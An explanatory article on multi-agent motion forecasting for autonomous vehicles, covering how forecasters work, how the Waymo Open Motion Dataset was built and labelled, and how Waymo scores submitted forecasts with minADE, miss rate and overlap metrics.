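# Multi-agent motion forecasting for autonomous vehicles and its benchmark, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset

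## What motion forecasting does in a self-driving car

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction or behaviour prediction, is the part of a self-driving car's software that predicts where nearby road users may go over the next few seconds. An agent is any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist whose motion the software tracks or predicts, and the self-driving car itself is called the ego vehicle. Waymo (2021), Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes the task through questions that drivers routinely answer, such as whether a pedestrian is trying to cross, whether a car is parked or about to pull out, and whether a speeding vehicle will stop at a stop sign. The company's Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a collection of recorded traffic released in March 2021, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for the task.

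### Between perception and planning

Engineers have traditionally split driving into sequential steps because they considered the whole problem too hard for a single learned system. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine et al., 2021) describes the usual division. Perception detects and tracks the objects around the car, using cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Motion prediction estimates what the other agents will do. Planning produces a path through the moving scene for the ego vehicle (the self-driving car itself).

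Perception reduces the sensor data to a list of agents. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes a set-up in which a tracker updates its estimate for every agent at a fixed rate, for example ten times a second. Each estimate contains the agent's bounding box (the rectangle it fills), position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turn. The forecaster takes a short history of these estimates and a detailed map of lanes and crosswalks, and it outputs future positions. The planner uses those positions to rule out paths that could end in a collision and to select a safe one, according to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025).

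A trajectory is a sequence of positions over time, and the horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches. On WOMD the horizon is 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 110 metres in that time, enough to cross an intersection. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) compare WOMD with earlier datasets that have horizons of 3 to 6 seconds. They chose the longer horizon because they consider it necessary for safe and human-like planning, and they say it makes the task harder.

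Treating forecasting and planning as separate steps has a known flaw because, as Ngiam and colleagues point out, each depends on the other. If the ego vehicle starts to merge, the driver behind may brake, but if that driver speeds up instead, the merge was a bad plan. A forecaster that runs before the planner has to predict what the other driver will do without knowing what the ego vehicle will do.

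### Why one path is not enough

A car's past motion often doesn't reveal where its driver intends to go. For example, a car in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left may do either, and its past motion fits both futures equally well until it signals or starts to turn. A forecaster that outputs a single path handles this ambiguity badly.

Take a car that reaches a fork. In the recorded data half the drivers go left and half go right, and at the end of the horizon the two groups are 20 metres apart, each 10 metres from the centre line. Let a model output one sideways position *c*, with left positive and right negative, and train it to make the squared error as small as possible. The expected error is

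½(*c* − 10)² + ½(*c* + 10)² = *c*² + 100,

which is smallest at *c* = 0. Committing to the left branch (*c* = 10) gives 200, twice as bad. The same sum applies at every earlier moment, so the model learns a path straight up the middle, over the kerb between the two roads, where nobody drives. Dropping the square does not rescue it. With plain distance, every *c* from −10 to 10 has the same expected error of 10 metres, so training has no reason to prefer a real road to the gap between roads. If one branch is more common, plain distance does favour that branch, and the forecast then omits the other one altogether.

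In *MultiPath*, Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) generated artificial three-way intersections where agents went left, straight on or right with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A model with a single output predicted the mean of all the paths, inside a band of uncertainty that widened as the paths diverged. Cui and colleagues also found that when a vehicle approaching an intersection could continue or turn right, their one-path model "roughly predicts mean of the two modes".

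The remedy is to output several trajectories. Each distinct possible future is called a mode and has a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to it. At the fork, a good forecaster gives two modes, left and right, each with a confidence of 0.5. Chai and colleagues tested forecasts of up to 6 seconds on about 200 hours of real driving. The average error was 3.26 metres for a constant-velocity forecast, 1.17 metres for a network that outputs one path, and 0.58 metres for the closest of five paths from their own model. The path their model ranked highest also had an error of 1.17 metres, so the improvement over the single-path network came entirely from the alternative paths.

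That gain needs some care, because picking the closest of five predicted futures requires knowing what happened. A planner doesn't know that, so it has to weigh the futures by the forecaster's confidence in each. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle paused at a stop sign, which may go forward or turn, so the ego vehicle has to allow for both. But if the forecaster also supplies many improbable futures without a meaningful ranking, it can make the ego vehicle brake abruptly in an ordinary situation.

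Confidence scores for single agents are still not enough when two agents compete for the same space. Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing, and each is equally likely to go first or to wait. A marginal prediction lists each car's futures separately, with a probability of 0.5 for going and 0.5 for waiting. A planner that combines these lists as if they were independent gets four outcomes with probability 0.25 each, including one in which both cars go and collide. A joint prediction describes both cars together in each mode, so here it has two modes: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits. Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* that marginal forecasts can lead an automated vehicle to brake harder than necessary, drive very conservatively, or carry out an unsafe plan based on a false assumption. Sorting through the combinations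 afterwards also takes a lot of computation, because eight agents with six modes each have 6⁸ combinations, about 1.7 million.

Results in this field come as a handful of scores:

- **Distance error** is the gap in metres between the path an agent really took and the closest predicted one, either averaged over time (minADE) or measured at the final moment (minFDE), and lower is better.
- **Miss rate** is the share of cases in which no predicted trajectory ends close enough to the true position, and again lower is better.
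- **Mean average precision (mAP)** runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when a model gives its greatest confidence to trajectories that turn out to match, across different kinds of movement such as left turns and U-turns.

The first WOMD entry that Abdel Madjid and colleagues list has a minADE of 0.55 metres and an mAP of 0.49, so its best trajectory was usually close to the true path, but its confidence scores had much more room for improvement.

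### The machinery in plain words

Almost all current forecasters are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with many adjustable values called parameters. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with 0.3 million to 20 million parameters. To train a network, engineers feed it recorded scenes and compare its output with what the agents did next. A formula called the training loss turns the difference into a single number, and an algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that number. The network learns whatever reduces the loss, so in the fork example, where the loss was squared error, it learned to predict a path that no driver takes.

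Most forecasters have an encoder, which turns the scene into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which turns those vectors into trajectories. A vector that represents one item, such as an agent at one moment, a stretch of lane or a traffic light, is called a token. In some newer models, pieces of the output are also called tokens. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025), a motion token is one small displacement from a fixed list, and the decoder picks one for each agent at each time step, much as a language model picks the next word.

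Attention is the operation through which tokens exchange information. The network computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others to get a relevance score for each, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the average of the values with those weights. In symbols,

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

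where *Q*, *K* and *V* collect the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Say the token of an approaching car has a scaled score of 2 for a pedestrian at the crosswalk and 0 for a van parked behind it. Softmax gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.88 and the van 0.12, so the car's updated vector mostly carries information about the pedestrian. Nobody programs these weights; they follow from the parameters that training has set. A network built mainly from attention layers is a transformer, the same design that underlies large language models.

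The output must also express uncertainty. A probability distribution assigns a likelihood to every possible position, and the most common choice is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which has one peak and a width. A single Gaussian fitted to the fork would peak in the middle, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and so would assign the highest likelihood to the empty gap. A mixture of distributions adds several curves together, each with its own weight. Two narrow Gaussians with weights of 0.5, one over each road, describe the fork correctly and assign almost no probability to the gap. Chai and colleagues use the weights to express uncertainty about what an agent intends to do, and the widths to express uncertainty about exactly how it will carry out that intention. Wu and colleagues call such Gaussian mixtures the de facto standard output of current forecasters.

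### From straight lines to transformers

The oldest method assumes that an agent will keep its current velocity, so its predicted position is its current position plus velocity multiplied by time. Engineers usually combine this with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last one and corrects the prediction with each new, noisy measurement. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) treats constant velocity as the "sanity check" that any highway forecaster should beat. This baseline is harder to beat than it seems because most vehicles in ordinary traffic drive straight at a steady speed.

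Such physics-based methods work well over short horizons. In tests by Cui and colleagues, a Kalman filter's forecast was off by 0.54 metres after one second, compared with 0.34 metres for a neural network that predicted one path. After six seconds the errors were 10.58 and 4.14 metres, and a version of the network that predicted three paths had an error of about 2.3 metres. The filter does not account for roads, traffic rules or other agents, which matter more over longer horizons. Mercedes-Benz engineers had tried to fix this by matching each vehicle to lanes on the map and generating the paths those lanes allow. Their forecasts were reasonable in common cases but wrong when a vehicle was matched to the wrong lane.

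Learned forecasters of the late 2010s used methods from computer vision. Cui and colleagues at Uber drew each agent's surroundings as a top-down colour image of 300 by 300 pixels, at 20 centimetres per pixel, and gave it to a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Chai and colleagues at Waymo stacked 15 top-down image layers, with road markings, speed limits, recent traffic-light states and the recent positions of vehicles. The images made it easy to combine very different information, but they took a lot of computation. Small filters are also poor at relating things that lie far apart, such as a car and the point well ahead where its lane merges with another.

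*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) replaces the image with polylines, which are chains of points joined by short vectors. Lane boundaries, crosswalks and past trajectories are already lines or shapes, so each can be stored as a polyline. The network first summarises each polyline separately, then relates the summaries through attention. Waymo's *VectorNet* (2020), a post for general readers, reports up to 18 per cent better performance than a standard convolutional network, with 29 per cent of the parameters and, for scenes with 50 agents, 20 per cent of the computation. The savings are better supported than the performance gain, since Gao and colleagues describe the accuracy as on par with the image-based method or better.

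Researchers then turned to transformers. Ngiam and colleagues applied attention across agents, time steps and map features, in a design that could be trained for either marginal or joint prediction. A year later, Nayakanti and colleagues found that a simple design, with one attention encoder for all the inputs together, achieved the best results then known on WOMD and on Argoverse, another public benchmark. Baniodeh and colleagues, also at Waymo, later used about 447,000 hours of recorded driving to train models that each forecast the other agents' motion and plan the ego vehicle's.

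Waymo's cars have also moved towards combining prediction with planning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a single encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) that helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car itself. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also shows driving actions and agent predictions as outputs of one decoder. The system still produces explicit objects and road features alongside its learned vectors, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the model proposes for the car.

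Most public benchmarks still separate forecasting from perception. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the most widely used ones, including WOMD, provide tracked histories and map context instead of raw sensor data. This lets a university group work on forecasting without first building a perception system. Abdel Madjid and colleagues stress that the histories a forecaster receives on the road are often noisy or incomplete, a difficulty it doesn't face in these benchmarks.

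## How the Waymo Open Motion Dataset was built

The tracks in WOMD are cleaner than those a car has while driving, because Waymo computed them after each drive from the complete recording. Waymo also favoured difficult recordings when choosing which to publish. Both decisions affect what a good benchmark score means, and they matter even more to traffic engineers who want to use the data to study how people and robotaxis drive.

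### From driving logs to segments

Most everyday driving is uneventful, as Waymo noted when it launched the dataset, so a random sample would contain few of the situations that make forecasting hard. Ettinger and colleagues therefore searched a collection of driving logs orders of magnitude larger than the dataset they released. They handwrote predicates, conditions that are either true or false of the agents at a given time, such as that agent A changed lanes at time *t*, or that A and B crossed paths with a certain gap in time and difference in heading. They stored these in a relational database so they could combine them into longer queries. For example, a query for unprotected left turns, in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, could require that A turns left and that A and an oncoming B cross paths a few seconds apart.

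The searches covered merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, left and right turns at intersections, and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. They also found pairs of agents that came very close to each other or accelerated hard. The team made each match into a 20-second segment with the interaction near the 10-second mark and recorded which two agents took part.

The resulting dataset has 103,354 segments, sampled ten times a second, totalling about 574 hours of driving. They come from San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Detroit and Seattle, and cover about 1,750 km of distinct road. Ettinger and colleagues calculated this distance by dividing the ground into 25-metre cells and counting the ones their cars had passed through. Each agent has a 3D position, heading, velocity and bounding-box dimensions at every step. A flag marks steps without a valid measurement,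 for instance because another vehicle blocked the sensors' view. According to Waymo's *Motion*, the dataset's specification, the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving of the ego vehicle without labelling which is which.

### Windows and splits

A forecasting example on WOMD has 91 steps: 10 in the past, the current one, and 80 in the future. Ettinger and colleagues cut seven such windows out of every 20-second training clip, starting at 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. The windows overlap heavily, with almost 64 seconds of data in total, and six of the seven include the ten-second mark. This is why *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) counts more than 530,000 scenarios, although only about 72,000 separate clips are available for training.

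Waymo assigned 70 per cent of the segments to training, 15 per cent to validation and 15 per cent to testing. It assigned them by applying a hash function to the recording date and the car's identity. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, so everything one car recorded on one day went into the same set. This keeps near-copies of training scenes out of the test set. However, the same intersection may appear in both the training and test sets if two cars recorded it, or if one car recorded it on two days.

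Waymo publishes the future trajectories for the training and validation sets. For the test set, it releases only the first 11 time steps and withholds the remaining 80.

### Labelling after the drive

The segments contain more than 20 million frames, and drawing boxes by hand around every agent in them would have cost too much. Ettinger and colleagues instead used an automatic system that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*. "Offboard" means the system runs in a data centre after the drive, without the time limits of a computer in a moving car.

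The system first uses a network to detect objects in the lidar scans and place a 3D box around each one. It combines five consecutive scans, repeats the detection with the scene rotated to ten different angles, and merges the results. A tracker then links the boxes across successive scans so that each object has a single track.

The last step refines the boxes object by object. A simple classifier first separates stationary vehicles from moving ones with over 99 per cent accuracy. For a stationary vehicle, the system merges the lidar points from all scans and fits a single box, which avoids the jitter of separate estimates. For a moving vehicle, it goes along the track and corrects each box using lidar points from the two scans before and the two after, as well as nearly the whole sequence of boxes.

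Later frames help, for example, when the ego vehicle passes a parked car. As it approaches from behind, its lidar may measure only the rear bumper, so the parked car's length is a guess. A few seconds later, it drives past and measures the side and front. An offboard system can use that later view to correct the earlier boxes, which an onboard system can't do.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect by counting a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, the shared volume divided by the combined volume, was above 70 per cent. Using the whole track instead of only the past raised the share of correct boxes from 77.6 to 82.3 per cent for stationary vehicles and from 84.3 to 85.7 per cent for moving ones. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the gains were 7.7 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. But the system is slow, taking about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a 20-second sequence.

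To compare the system with people, Qi and colleagues had three experienced labellers re-annotate five random sequences from the validation set of Waymo's older Perception Dataset. They scored both the people and the system against the published labels using average precision, which is high when a labeller finds every object and adds few false ones. People scored 86.5 out of 100 and the system 85.4. At the stricter threshold the gap was wider, with people at 60.5 and the system at 56.9, mostly because the system misjudged heights. The system did slightly better than people (87.6 against 86.3) when boxes were compared from above, which ignores height, and forecasting where a car will go depends mainly on that view.

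The labellers' boxes overlapped the published ones by only 81 per cent on average, so the reference is uncertain. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the comparison in metres on the same five sequences. The offboard boxes had position errors similar to those of human labels, while a conventional detector and tracker had a clearly higher average error.

This evidence is reassuring but narrow. The five sequences cover only 100 seconds of driving, and the published comparisons are for vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists. The boxes were also compared frame by frame, so the results don't show whether the accelerations and sudden changes of speed in the finished tracks are right. Labelling has improved since then. In the same kind of test, *DetZero* (2023) scored 3.8 points higher than the average human labels and 4.9 points higher than the system of Qi and colleagues.

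### Which agents a model has to predict

The validation and test data each have a standard and an interactive split. In the standard split, models forecast up to 8 agents per scene. Ettinger and colleagues included at least two agents of each type where the scene had them, and favoured agents that did not simply move straight ahead at a constant speed. This selection makes the task much harder than forecasting ordinary traffic. For vehicles in the standard validation set, a constant-velocity forecast was off by 11 metres on average over the 8 seconds. In the interactive split, models forecast only the two agents that the database search had found.

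The two splits also use different windows. Interactive windows start 4, 5 or 6 seconds into the segment, and the forecast begins one second later. The interaction happens around the ten-second mark, which is 3 to 5 seconds into the forecast. Standard windows start at 0, 5 or 10 seconds, and only the middle one includes the ten-second mark in its forecast period. The early window ends before the mark, and the late window's forecast begins a second after it. Much of the standard set therefore covers the lead-up to an interaction or its aftermath.

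Every scene contains at least one vehicle, 57 per cent contain a pedestrian and 16 per cent a cyclist. In 46 per cent of scenes there are more than 32 agents. Models have to predict only some of these agents. In the standard validation set, 33.5 per cent of scenes have at least one pedestrian to predict and 10.4 per cent have at least one cyclist. In the interactive validation set, models predict pairs of agents, of which 77.5 per cent are two vehicles, 14.9 per cent a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6 per cent a vehicle and a cyclist. There are no pairs of pedestrians, so this set can't be used to test how pedestrians make way for each other.

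### How interactive the interactive split is

Two agents can be close together without influencing each other, so Ettinger and colleagues tested for influence with a method from *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021). They trained one model to forecast agent B's motion both with and without agent A's future motion as an input. If A has no effect on B, the two forecasts should be the same. If A is about to change lanes in front of B, the forecast that uses A's motion should give a higher probability that B slows down.

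The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two forecasts are. For a distribution *P* (here the forecast that includes A's future) and a distribution *Q* (the forecast without it), it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *x*. Suppose the model, without knowing A's plan, gives B a 30 per cent chance of braking and a 70 per cent chance of keeping its speed. Once the model knows that A will cut in, it changes these to 90 and 10 per cent. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If A's plan changed nothing, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm 0, and so would the divergence.

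In the interactive validation set, 73 per cent of agent pairs had a divergence above 10, compared with 48 per cent in the standard set. The shares above 50 were 45 and 28 per cent. These values are much larger than the one in the example because they are computed over distributions of whole 8-second trajectories. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the divergence is *d*²/(2σ²). If the model treats the time steps as independent, the divergences of all steps add up. With σ at 1 metre, moving the predicted path by half a metre at each of 80 steps gives 80 × 0.125 = 10. A value of 10 can therefore reflect a fairly small change in the forecast, which helps to explain why almost half the pairs in the standard set exceed it.

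Another weakness of the test is that A's future can help predict B's even when A has no influence on B. If two cars are waiting at the same red light, knowing when A moves off shows when the light turned green, which improves the forecast for B even if B's driver never looks at A.

In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) checked measures of interactivity against human judgement. Five people compared pairs of scenes from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and picked the more interactive one. The researchers then trained a model on these choices to rank all the scenes. Scores based on KL divergence had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with this ranking, where 1 means an identical order. Simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest agent, had correlations below 0.3.

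The Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for the distance between predicted positions, did slightly better at 0.81. Ding and colleagues got their best results by altering an agent's past, and they suspect that leaked information hurts models that receive an agent's future. KL divergence is therefore reasonable evidence that the interactive split contains more interaction on average, but a high value for one pair does not prove that one driver reacted to the other.

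### Versions, and two other datasets

Waymo lists six versions of the dataset:

| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | March 2021 | First release: 103,354 segments with maps |
| v1.1 | August 2021 | Lane connections, lane boundaries and neighbouring lanes |
| v1.2 | March 2023 | Lidar data for the first second of each window; driveway entrances; more map points in one of the two file formats |
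| v1.2.1 | March 2024 | Data from eight cameras, as numerical summaries instead of images |
| v1.3.0 | October 2024 | Better time alignment of traffic-light states |
| v1.3.1 | October 2025 | Valid routes that the ego vehicle could take (*sdc_paths*) |

Some releases also corrected mistakes. For example, Waymo says the lidar data did not line up with the map in some frames until v1.2.1. None of the updates added new driving, so v1.3.1 still tests models on traffic from before March 2021.

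Argoverse 2 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) is a public alternative to WOMD. It is larger, with 250,000 scenarios and 763 hours of data, also from six US cities. It provides 5 seconds of history and requires a 6-second forecast, whereas WOMD provides 1 second and requires an 8-second forecast. It evaluates forecasts for five kinds of agent, including buses and motorcyclists, compared with three in WOMD. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that its tracking is imperfect. nuScenes is far smaller, with 5.5 hours of data from two cities, sampled twice a second, and a 6-second forecast horizon.

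### A comparison with traffic in Phoenix

Traffic-flow researchers also use WOMD to study how robotaxis and the people around them drive. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether it suits that purpose. They suspected that the offboard labelling smooths away start-up delays, abrupt braking and other sudden changes. The 20-second segments also cut off longer histories, such as a car's progress through several traffic lights.

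As an independent reference, the researchers used video from a helicopter that followed driverless robotaxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in late January 2023. The helicopter flew at 500 feet with an 8K camera, in sunny weather between 11 am and 5 pm. To check the accuracy of their own tracks, they noted by hand when vehicles passed 40 points along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road. The distances travelled were off by 0.28 metres on average in the direction of travel, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres.

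They first measured headways in queues at traffic lights, meaning the time between one vehicle setting off across the line and the next. Robotaxis behind a human driver in Phoenix had headways of about 2 seconds, shorter than any in WOMD, but the sample was only seven robotaxis. Headways for human drivers behind other human drivers did not differ significantly between Phoenix and WOMD. This does not fit well with the idea that smoothing lengthens headways, since smoothing should affect those drivers too. However, WOMD's human headways were longer than those Lin and Thomas measured at three US intersections in 2005. The second car in the queue took 2.89 seconds in WOMD and 2.31 in the older study.

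Zhang and colleagues next compared cars braking to a stop behind another vehicle, using 38 cases from Phoenix and 775 from WOMD. They described each moment by the gap between the vehicles, the difference in speed and the speed of the car behind. They then used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences in time until they match as well as possible, so a driver who does the same thing half a second later counts as similar.

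Measurement noise in the helicopter data would make the two datasets look more different than they are. The researchers corrected for this with simulation-extrapolation. They added increasing amounts of artificial noise, recorded how the distances grew, and extended the curve backwards to estimate the distance without noise. After the correction, the Phoenix stops still differed more from those in WOMD than WOMD's stops differed from each other. The researchers then shuffled the distance labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced so large a gap.

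Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to lane changes, with 13 from Phoenix and 200 from WOMD, and again found a difference (*p* = 0.0086). They advise readers to look at the size of this effect more than at the exact *p*-value. The *p*-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they shuffled thousands of distances as if each were a separate observation, although all the distances that involve Phoenix come from just 38 stops or 13 lane changes.

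The study concludes from the three comparisons that WOMD underrepresents short headways and abrupt braking, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. The Phoenix recordings come from one area in 2023, while WOMD covers six cities before 2021. The robotaxi software changed between the two, and the roads, traffic and sensors also differ. The study can't separate these differences from the effect of smoothing, and the headway results fit a software change at least as well as they fit smoothing.

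The doubts are serious for behavioural research, whatever their cause. A model of traffic flow needs realistic frequencies of short gaps and hard stops, and WOMD could not supply them even with perfect tracks, because Waymo selected its segments for their interactions. The errors matter less for a forecasting benchmark. Every entrant gets the same histories and has to predict the same hidden futures, so smoothed tracks can still show which of two models forecasts better. Zhang and colleagues did not test any forecasters, and nothing in their results suggests that the rankings are wrong. However, the scores may not reflect how well a forecaster would perform on the road. If hard stops are too rare in the training data, it learns to assign them too low a probability, and if they are also too rare in the test set, that error will seldom lower its score.

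## How a forecast is scored

Only Waymo has the recordings of what happened next in the test set, so a research team uploads its predictions and Waymo compares them with those recordings. Each team may submit three times every 30 days, which limits how far it can tune a model to the hidden data. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the leaderboards stayed open in 2026, although Waymo ran no formal competition that year.

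### What a team submits

For the standard split, Waymo's *Motion Prediction* allows up to six trajectories for each of up to eight agents, each trajectory with its own confidence score. A trajectory consists of exactly 16 positions, two per second, starting half a second into the future. For the interactive split, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* allows up to six joint predictions, each with one trajectory for each of the two agents and a single confidence score for the pair.

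Six forecasts are few for a pair of agents, since the pair has 36 possible combinations if each agent has six plausible futures. The format also leaves out the widths of the Gaussians that many forecasters predict, so the benchmark doesn't test whether those widths are right.

Waymo calculates each score separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The main score is the average of these nine results, so the three agent types count equally however often they occur. Waymo scores a pair under its rarer type, so a car and a cyclist count as a cyclist pair. In the interactive validation set, vehicle pairs outnumber cyclist pairs by about ten to one, so one cyclist pair has about ten times as much influence on the average distance error as one vehicle pair.

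### Distance to the closest prediction

Let *y*(*t*) be an agent's true position at step *t* and *x*ₖ(*t*) its position in the *k*-th predicted trajectory. The minimum average displacement error and the minimum final displacement error are

minADE = minₖ (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*x*ₖ(*t*) − *y*(*t*)‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖*x*ₖ(*T*) − *y*(*T*)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance and *T* is the last step that counts: step 6 at the 3-second mark, step 10 at 5 seconds and step 16 at 8 seconds. Waymo looks for the minimum afresh each time. The trajectory with the lowest average error may therefore differ from the one with the best end point, and the best trajectory over 3 seconds may be a poor one over 8.

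For a group of *M* agents, with *j* as the index of the agent, the joint versions are

minADE = minₖ (1/*M*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*x*ⱼₖ(*t*) − *y*ⱼ(*t*)‖

minFDE = minₖ (1/*M*) Σⱼ ‖*x*ⱼₖ(*T*) − *y*ⱼ(*T*)‖.

The minimum now comes before the sum over agents, so both agents' errors must come from the same prediction. Suppose cars A and B meet at a crossing, and A goes first while B waits. A model offers two joint predictions. In one, both cars go, with errors of 1 metre for A and 13 metres for B. In the other, both wait, with errors of 15 metres for A and 1 metre for B. If each car were scored on its own best trajectory, the average error would be 1 metre. But neither prediction describes what the two cars did, so the joint error is 7 metres, the smaller of (1 + 13)/2 and (15 + 1)/2.

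Averaging over the three time marks hides how quickly errors grow. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple baseline to predict pairs jointly with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Its joint minADE for vehicles was 0.65 metres at 3 seconds, 1.59 at 5 and 3.81 at 8. The average of the three, 2.02 metres, is just over half the error for the full 8 seconds.

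Distance errors also depend on how fast agents move. On the standard test set, the best LSTM baseline had a minADE at 8 seconds of 0.64 metres for pedestrians and 1.34 metres for vehicles. A person on foot covers only about 11 metres in that time, so the lower error doesn't mean that pedestrians are easier to understand.

### Hits and misses

The miss rate partly accounts for an agent's speed. A prediction is a hit if its position at the time mark lies inside a box around the true position, and an agent counts as a miss if none of its predictions is a hit. Ettinger and colleagues wanted the test to be stricter for slow agents and for the near future. They also wanted to treat sideways errors, which may put a car in the wrong lane, differently from errors along the road, which usually come from predicting the wrong speed.

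Waymo first rotates the error so that one axis points along the agent's true heading at the time mark. If the error is (*e*₁, *e*₂) on the map and the heading makes an angle *θ* with the first axis, the two parts are

longitudinal error = *e*₁ cos *θ* + *e*₂ sin *θ*

lateral error = −*e*₁ sin *θ* + *e*₂ cos *θ*.

Both must be smaller, ignoring their signs, than limits that depend on the time mark and on the agent's speed *v* when the forecast begins. The full limits apply above 11 metres per second, about 40 km/h. Below 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace, they shrink by half. In between, the scale is

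0.5 + 0.5 × (*v* − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4).

A car that starts at 6.2 metres per second has a scaling factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so its limits at 8 seconds are 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 metres sideways and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 metres along the road.

| Time mark | Limits above 11 m/s (lateral, longitudinal) | At 6.2 m/s | Below 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 m, 2 m | 0.75 m, 1.5 m | 0.5 m, 1 m |
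| 5 seconds | 1.8 m, 3.6 m | 1.35 m, 2.7 m | 0.9 m, 1.8 m |
| 8 seconds | 3 m, 6 m | 2.25 m, 4.5 m | 1.5 m, 3 m |

Suppose this car begins by driving east, turns left and is heading north after 8 seconds. One prediction ends 4 metres south and 1 metre west of the true position. The predicted car follows the right path a little too slowly, and the prediction counts as a hit. A second prediction ends 1 metre south and 2.5 metres west of the true position. It counts as a miss because 2.5 metres is too far to the side, even though it ends only 2.7 metres from the true position, while the first ends 4.1 metres away.

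The choice of heading matters for turns. The appendix to the 2021 paper by Ettinger and colleagues defines the rotation by the heading at the start of the forecast, while Waymo's challenge rules use the heading at the time mark. Using the starting heading, which is east in the example, would reverse both verdicts. The challenge rule makes more sense because the lane that matters is the one the car ends up in.

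Because the limits depend on starting speed, a car waiting at a red light gets the tightest ones, even if it then drives off and is well beyond the junction 8 seconds later. If it accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, setting off half a second later would change its final position by almost 6 metres, twice its longitudinal limit of 3 metres. A car that brakes to a halt from 12 metres per second gets the full 6-metre limit, although its end point may be much easier to predict.

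The test also applies to one moment at a time. A trajectory that cuts across a pavement can still count as a hit at 8 seconds if it ends in the right place, and the hit at 3 seconds may come from a different trajectory.

For pairs, a hit requires both agents to be inside their boxes in the same joint prediction, which is much harder. *MotionLM* (2023), which describes a Waymo forecaster that generates the paths of several agents step by step, reports results for single agents and for pairs on the interactive validation set. The model missed 14 per cent of agents when they were scored one at a time. Under joint scoring, it missed 41 per cent of pairs when eight trained copies were combined and 49 per cent when one was used. If each agent were missed independently at a rate of 14 per cent, only 26 per cent of pairs would include a miss. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from having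 to get both agents right in the same prediction, with only six attempts.

### Predicted collisions

The overlap rate is meant to catch forecasts that end close to the truth but take a car through another vehicle on the way. For each agent, Waymo takes the trajectory with the highest confidence and checks whether the agent's box ever touches the box of another object, with the other objects following their recorded paths. The rate is the number of agents with at least one overlap divided by the number of agents to predict.

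To score overlap for a pair of agents, Waymo uses the joint prediction with the highest confidence and counts at most one overlap. According to Waymo, contact between the two predicted agents also counts, but *MotionLM* says the benchmark compares predictions only with recorded paths. The paper therefore adds another measure, the prediction overlap rate, which counts scenes where two predicted boxes collide. On the interactive test set, this rate ranged from 7.5 per cent for the original LSTM baseline to 2.6 per cent for MotionLM.

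Waymo's overlap rate counts collisions only in a model's top-ranked prediction and ignores the other five. If the second-ranked prediction put two cars in the same place, the score would be the same, even if the model was almost as confident in that prediction as in its first. The rate also ignores objects that come into view after the forecast begins. In the single-agent version, two predicted paths can cross without penalty as long as each avoids the other agent's recorded path.

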